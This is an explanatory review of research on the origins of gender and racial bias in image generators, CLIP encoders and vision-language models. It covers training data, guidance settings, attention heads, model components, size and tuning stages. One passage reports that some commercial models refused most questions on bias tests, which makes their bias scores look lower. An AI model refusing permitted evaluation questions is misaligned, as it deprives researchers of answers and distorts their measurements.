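Most of the apparent amplification comes from how people write captions, which is a property of the data. A user who asks for an engineer still gets a woman 10 per cent of the time, although 25 per cent of the engineers in the training images are women. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people type. Despite their correction, the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the drop from 25 to 10 per cent as an example of amplification.

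Their average also leaves out occupations where the training images show mostly one gender and the generated images show mostly the other. The model's output may differ most from its training data in these cases, and Girrbach and colleagues found many of them. Stable Diffusion also encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained on private data, so some of Stable Diffusion's bias may come from a dataset that nobody outside OpenAI can count.

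The mismatch also affects the fit for LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues counted captions that contain gender words together with captions that don't, but tested the models with the category alone. Repeating the fit with only the captions without gender words would show whether it improves.

### Settings that change bias after training

An image generator's bias can change even when its training data and the trained model stay the same. Stable Diffusion makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of steps for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". With more steps, the share of men in the images rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, so the share of women fell by about three quarters.

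A second setting, the guidance scale $w$, controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step, the program calculates one correction with the prompt, $s_{\text{prompt}}$, and one without it, $s_{\text{none}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$s=s_{\text{prompt}}+w\,(s_{\text{prompt}}-s_{\text{none}})$$

If pictures of lawyers differ from other pictures partly in showing more men, a higher $w$ exaggerates that difference too. Roos and colleagues trained models on data with a known bias and found that low guidance could bring the bias below the data's level, while high guidance raised it above that level. A method that reduces bias at one guidance scale may fail at another, according to work cited in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). Any figure for amplification in an image generator therefore applies only to the settings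 used. CLIP-style models have no such settings, but the wording of the captions can similarly change their results.

### Tracing a bias to training examples

Counts describe whole categories, so they can't identify which image-caption pairs produced a stereotype. The direct way to find those pairs is to remove one pair at a time, retrain the model and measure the change, but for LAION-400M that would take about 400 million training runs. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating how the model's predictions would change if one training example had slightly more weight (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025).

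These estimates can be poor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. The estimates are also harder to make for CLIP. Its loss function compares each image with every caption in the batch, so the influence of an image-caption pair depends on the other pairs in its batch.

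No published study seems to trace a social bias in a CLIP-style model to individual training pairs. The closest recent work is on a language model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They tested whether the model could tell which of two professions a pronoun refers to, and selected sentences that it got right only when the pronoun matched the stereotype. They then searched one portion of the training text for documents that mention the professions in those sentences, changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender and retrained the model on that portion.

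The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences shrank in both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. The researchers ran each version three times because even identical data gave slightly different results. The smaller gap is direct evidence that documents pairing professions with pronouns contribute to the bias, but the researchers changed all of these documents together, so it doesn't show which ones mattered.

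The researchers also tested factual knowledge, and the results suggest a limit to what counts can explain. For example, replacing every document that mentions both "Paris" and "France" made the model less likely to learn that Paris is the capital. But across all the facts tested, accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. The model must have learned the rest from earlier training text or indirect connections. Similar connections could explain part of the variation in CLIP's gender bias that the counts don't explain.

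### Locating a bias inside the model

Researchers can also search the trained network itself. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) examined a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. Its 384 attention heads each combine information from different patches of the picture. The encoder's output is a sum that includes each head's contribution, so the team could compare each contribution with the text vectors for occupations and for words such as "man" and "woman".

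They selected four heads that seemed to carry gender information and replaced each one's output with its average over all the pictures. Each head then contributed the same thing to every picture, so it could no longer help distinguish women from men. They tested the change on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations and measured bias with Cramér's $V$, which is 0 when the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender and 1 when the relation is as strong as possible.

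| | Original model | Four heads averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias ($V$) | 0.381 | 0.362 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Female doctors labelled "doctor" | 13.4% | 29.6% |
| Female doctors labelled "nurse" | 78.2% | 55.3% |
| Male doctors labelled "doctor" | 37.2% | 38.3% |

A single head in the last layer produced most of the improvement for doctors. Overall, bias fell by only 5 per cent, and accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points. For age, averaging three heads lowered $V$ only from 0.224 to 0.222, so age bias may be spread more widely through the network.

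The team chose its selection thresholds by searching for the lowest $V$ on the same photographs, which favours the selected heads over the random heads used as controls. But averaging random heads from the same layers left $V$ at 0.381 with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the search probably doesn't explain the whole drop of 0.019.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) also looks for bias in individual heads. Such work can show where a trained model handles gender, but not why it learned to handle it that way. If many captions in LAION-2B link nurses with women, the trained model has to store that link somewhere, and a search will find it there. If the data contains only a weak link and the network amplifies it, the search could find the same head, and averaging that head's output could have the same effect. Yasser and colleagues tested one checkpoint, so neither the data nor the architecture varied.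 To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same encoder on original and balanced data, with several seeds for each, and compare how much gender bias disappears when the outputs of the corresponding heads are averaged.

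## Models that generate text: encoder, language model or later training

A model that answers questions about pictures is made of separate parts. LLaVA, an open research model, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL both consist of an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them. When such a model calls a woman in a white coat a nurse, the stereotype could come from the image-caption pairs used to train the encoder, the text used to train the language model, or the later training that turned the parts into an assistant. Investigators therefore have to consider each component and training stage as a possible source of bias, as well as the data and model size.

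### How the parts fit together

The image encoder, often taken from a CLIP-style model, turns a picture $x$ into vectors. The connector, usually a small network, converts them into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then predicts the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a notation close to that of *FairLLaVA* (2026),

$$\tilde v=\psi(E(x)),\qquad p(r_t\mid x,u,r_{<t})=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LM}(\tilde v,u,r_{<t})\big)$$

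Here $E$ is the encoder, $\psi$ the connector, $u$ the user's instruction, $r_t$ the next token and $r_{<t}$ the answer so far. The softmax turns the language model's scores into probabilities.

Because of the last term, the model can produce a stereotype without relying on the picture. Once the answer begins with "She is a", the language model may continue with "nurse" because of the text it was trained on, whatever the encoder detected.

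Ramos and colleagues used a typical training recipe. They took an encoder and a language model that others had trained, and trained the connector on 558,000 image-caption pairs. They then used instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions about pictures paired with good answers. Many developers add preference tuning, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Each stage has its own data, so the training data of such a model consists of four or five datasets.

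Investigators test a component by building two models that differ only in that component, and test a training stage by measuring one model's bias just before and just after it. Swapping encoders can change both the encoder's design and the data it was trained on. If replacing OpenAI's encoder with one trained on LAION lowers bias, the encoder made the difference, but either its data or its design could be responsible. Isolating the effect of the data requires two encoders with the same architecture and different training data.

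### Does the encoder's bias carry through?

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, 2025) report that an encoder's bias carries over strongly into the tasks people use it for. Ramos and colleagues found hardly any such link.

Ghate and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 and BLIP-2 on photographs of Asian, Black and White men and women. In one experiment, they scored each face by how much closer it lay to the 25 most positive words in a list than to the 25 most negative. They then used the model to retrieve the 500 words closest to the face, from about 20,000, and averaged people's pleasantness ratings of those words. For each group, they correlated the two scores across its 1,000 images. The average correlation over 114 such analyses was 0.83.

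Much of that agreement follows from the method, because both numbers come from the same vectors and the same cosines. A face that lies close to pleasant words will tend to retrieve pleasant words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the result isn't trivial, because the correlation varies between groups. With BLIP-2, for example, it was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men when group names were used to retrieve pictures.

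They also report stronger correlations in larger, better-performing models. For images of White women, the correlation was 0.78 with ViT-B/32 and 0.88 with ViT-L/14. But the evidence comes mainly from this one pair of encoders, which differ in patch width as well as model size, and a higher correlation doesn't mean more bias.

Ramos and colleagues tested whether encoders with more bias produce more biased question-answering and captioning models. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model, Phi-3. They froze the encoder and the language model, trained only the connector, and used the same data and settings for all ten.

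None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 ($p=0.06$). But with only ten models, the study could easily have missed a real link. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test of this size would detect it only about three times in ten.

They attribute the lack of a link to convergence. Because the language model is frozen, every connector has to translate image vectors into the same vector space, and the translated vectors end up alike. To measure this, they calculated the similarity between every pair of pictures in PHASE for each model, then compared the resulting lists across models. The average similarity between the lists rose from 0.940 before the training to 0.994 after it.

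That rise is weaker evidence than it looks if the team also compared the lists by cosine, as the paper's description suggests. Suppose one model gives two pairs of pictures similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.9. The models rank the pairs in opposite order, yet the cosine between their lists is 0.993. If the connectors only make the language model's representations of all pictures more similar, the score will rise even where the models still rank pairs differently. Correlating the lists would avoid this problem.

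The studies' results are compatible because the studies test different things. Ghate and colleagues use the encoder directly and compare pictures within one model, while Ramos and colleagues train on top of the encoder and compare models. Suppose three faces score −0.2, 0 and 0.2 in one encoder and −0.4, 0 and 0.4 in another, and the words retrieved for them have pleasantness ratings of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with both encoders. The correlation between scores and ratings is 1 within each encoder, but the results from the encoder with twice the spread are no more biased.

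The experiment by Ramos and colleagues supports the claim that differences in bias among these ten encoders mattered little, which is narrower than their conclusion that the encoder's bias is "largely irrelevant" to the final model's. All ten encoders learned from LAION data, so they probably share many stereotypes, and a correlation across models can't detect the effect of what they share. A better test would build one model on the original SigLIP and another on SigLIP 2, with the same later training, since Google trained SigLIP 2 on gender-balanced data and its preference for "men" is much weaker.

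### Retraining or replacing one part

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) looked for the more biased component by retraining one part of a model at a time on celebrity photographs that run against gender stereotypes, while freezing the rest. They tested the models on VisoGender, in which a model has to identify the gender of people at work. The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women in percentage points, with average accuracy in brackets. PaliGemma 2 is a text-generating model from Google.

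| Part retrained | CLIP, one person | CLIP, two people | PaliGemma 2, one person | PaliGemma 2, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (94%) | 30 (56%) | 33 (63%) | 45 (68%) |
| Text side | 5 (94%) | 17 (57%) | 1 (99%) | 7 (75%) |
| Image encoder | 0 (97%) | 8 (58%) | 3 (40%) | 18 (56%) |
| Both | 0 (97%) | 7 (63%) | 1 (97%) | 10 (81%) |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the image encoder is the more biased part of CLIP and that the language model is the more biased part of PaliGemma 2. On pictures of one person, retraining PaliGemma 2's encoder narrowed the gap almost as much as retraining its language model, but only because accuracy fell to 40 per cent for everyone. The language model also has more parameters than the encoder (2.5 billion against 0.5 billion), so retraining it can change more.

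Retraining may also simply have given the model practice in naming a person's gender, which is what VisoGender tests. The captions on the training photographs use words such as "he" and "she", and the researchers defined stereotypes by features such as beards, fringes and smiles. Correcting a bias by retraining one part of a model also doesn't show that the bias came from that part, because a language model can learn to compensate for a skewed encoder.

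Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, changed the output of individual layers in trained models without retraining them. They asked a model whether a photograph showed, say, a female doctor, then asked about a male doctor. While the model processed the second question, they partly replaced one layer's output with that layer's output from the first question. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the replacement at the last language layer accounted for 65 per cent of the change in the answer on one set of photographs, compared with about 34 per cent for layers of the image encoder.

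Both questions used the same photograph, so the design favours the language layers. LLaVA's encoder processes the picture without the question, so its output should be identical both times and replacing it should change nothing. The 34 per cent may be a baseline unrelated to the encoder, especially as the first language layer has nearly the same figure. Zhao and colleagues also found that a layer's sensitivity was a poor guide to where an intervention would reduce bias, with a correlation of 0.33 across six layers.

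Studies that swap the language model are harder to find. Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 22 open models in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, including BakLLaVA, a relative of LLaVA-1.5 with a different language model. BakLLaVA linked 19 of 20 personality traits significantly more to one gender, but every model did so for more than 65 per cent of the traits. A different team built BakLLaVA, so it may differ from LLaVA-1.5 in more than its language model. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared four model families at two sizes each in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* and suggest that architecture and size interact. The families differ in both training data and design, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

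### Pictures against text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-MMBias*, compared how a model treats students shown in pictures with how it treats students described in writing. They generated 1,350 portraits of students who differ in race, gender, family background, hobbies and health. One test measured how strongly a model associates groups with concepts such as education. Another had it choose between two equally qualified students. Each test gives an index from 0 to 1, and bias is more severe the further the index is from the neutral value of 0.5. The comparison between pictures and text covers one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

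| | Association, text | Association, picture | Choice, text | Choice, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Family background | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobbies | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

If GPT-4o never refused, a severity of 0.187 means it picked the favoured student about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent when it had only text. Most of the models in the study favoured students from poorer families, so the bias was not always against disadvantaged people.

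*Melange* (2026) reports a similar effect across 23 open models from nine families. Switching from text to pictures lowered the models' fairness scores by 0.291 on average. The models identified the people's characteristics correctly 90 to 95 per cent of the time, so misidentification doesn't explain the drop.

Li and colleagues call pictures a "backdoor" around safety training that mostly covers text, which would make later training responsible for the difference. Another possible explanation is that the model has learned to be careful when a prompt names a person's race, as the written profiles do, but not when a portrait only shows it. A study of language models summarized in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found the same contrast in text alone, with little prejudice when the text named a person's race but a substantial amount when African American English implied it. Comparing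 portraits with text that only hints at race would help to separate the two explanations. Generated portraits can also add stereotypes, although Li and colleagues had experts remove the obvious cases.

### Size has no consistent effect

In *Edu-MMBias*, the larger LLaVA models are less biased, while among the Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the 8-billion model is the most biased. The LLaVA result is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three models are different products: LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 with 4 billion parameters, LLaVA-Critic-R1 with 7 billion and LLaVA-v1.6 with 13 billion. The Qwen3-VL models are a better comparison, but the peak depends on a single model.

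An earlier test, *GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite trend in LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5's bias score rose from 1.85 at 7 billion parameters to 2.91 at 13 billion, and its accuracy on the same questions rose from 52 to 59 per cent. If each question has two possible answers, as scores near 50 suggest, the smaller model was mostly guessing, and a model that guesses can't show much of a stereotype. Eight models in the study rank in almost the same order by bias as by accuracy (a correlation of 0.95).

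Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) compare models of the same generation in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*. They attached a photograph of a face, presented it as the user's own, and asked for a story about an imaginary person. An unbiased model should give the character the same range of occupations and other traits whoever the user is. Scores run from 0 to 100.

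| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Gender bias | Racial bias |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6: 7, 13, 34 | 47.8, 31.5, 24.4 | 22.5, 22.3, 26.9 |
| InternVL3: 8, 14, 38 | 40.3, 37.6, 41.7 | 22.0, 24.5, 25.3 |
| InternVL3.5: 8, 14, 38 | 41.2, 48.0, 28.4 | 22.6, 26.5, 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL: 7, 32 | 27.3, 35.1 | 21.9, 23.9 |
| Gemma 3: 12, 27 | 42.7, 21.6 | 25.0, 23.7 |

Racial bias is highest in the largest model of every family except Google's Gemma 3, while gender bias follows no pattern with size. Some of each score is probably chance, since even an unbiased model would split ten stories about an occupation evenly between men and women only about a quarter of the time. The effect of size also depends on the test. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models are consistently fairer in *Melange*, but the larger one tested here is more biased on both race and gender.

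### Instruction and preference tuning

The clearest comparisons of training stages come from text-only models, because some developers release a checkpoint after each stage. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested four checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open language model. Instruction tuning roughly doubled the share of biased results, to 35.8 per cent. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it to 46.2 per cent, and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 51.5 per cent. These percentages depend on the study's definition of bias and may not apply to social stereotypes in vision-language models. The same design would work for testing those models.

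Preference tuning seems to change the social bias in a model's open statements more than the bias in its associations. One study covered in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* found that it reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias in place. *Aligning to What?* (2025) tuned Llama 3 and Mistral on several sets of preferences and found that covert racial bias changed little. Tuning can also shift the direction of a bias. In another study, instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants, and the effects were much weaker in the models before tuning.

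Refusals complicate any comparison of a model before and after tuning. Hirota and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 per cent of the questions in four older bias tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81 to 100 per cent. Li and colleagues count a refusal as a neutral 0.5, so tuning can lower a model's severity score just by making it refuse more often. A model that picks the favoured student 70 per cent of the time has a severity of 0.2. If tuning makes it refuse half the questions, its severity falls to 0.1, even if it still picks the favoured student in 70 per cent of the questions it answers.

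Fewer studies have examined models that take images as input. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) reports that DPO, a preference-tuning method, reduced bias when designed to do so, though less than a correction applied after training. We can't infer from this how ordinary preference tuning affects bias.

The best evidence on ordinary preferences comes from video generators, which produce no text. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) started from one video model and tuned it with several reward models, which are networks that learn from human choices to score outputs. The human choices favoured images of White people and were not neutral on gender. The reward models amplified these preferences, and the tuned generators reproduced them. The videos shifted towards men or women, depending on which the reward model scored higher. Since the starting model was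 the same, the preference data caused the difference.

No published study seems to have followed a social bias through every training stage of a text-generating vision-language model. With an open recipe such as LLaVA's, a researcher could save the model after connector training, instruction tuning and preference tuning, using several random seeds for each. Comparing the probabilities of "nurse" and "doctor" as the next word would work better than comparing written answers, because early checkpoints don't follow instructions well.

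### What developers do not disclose

Commercial models had less bias than open ones in the story test by Hirota and colleagues, with an average score of 19.0 against 29.3. The researchers suggest that continuous monitoring and updating may be part of the reason, because safety training alone doesn't explain the difference. The open model Gemma 3 had safety training, yet its 12-billion-parameter version scored 42.7 for gender. The researchers add that most of the developers disclose too little about training data and later tuning for outsiders to isolate the effects of either.

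Researchers can't use some methods on commercial models because companies don't release the necessary information. Li and colleagues couldn't list parameter counts for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 or Grok 4, so these models can't help to estimate the effect of size. Without the training data, researchers can't count how often it shows women as nurses, and without checkpoints from before and after preference tuning, they can't measure what the tuning changed. Commercial services also generally don't return the answer probabilities required for the test by Girrbach and colleagues. Because companies keep updating their models, a difference between two audits may reflect an unannounced change.

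Public weights let an investigator swap or freeze a model's components, but they aren't enough to trace a bias to the data. Of the 20 models that Hirota and colleagues tested, 16 have public weights, yet the complaint about disclosure applies to most of the 20. Even the models that Ramos and colleagues built contain Phi-3, whose training text Microsoft has not released. If an encoder trained on LAION were connected to OLMo, whose training text is public, investigators could examine the data behind both main parts of the model.
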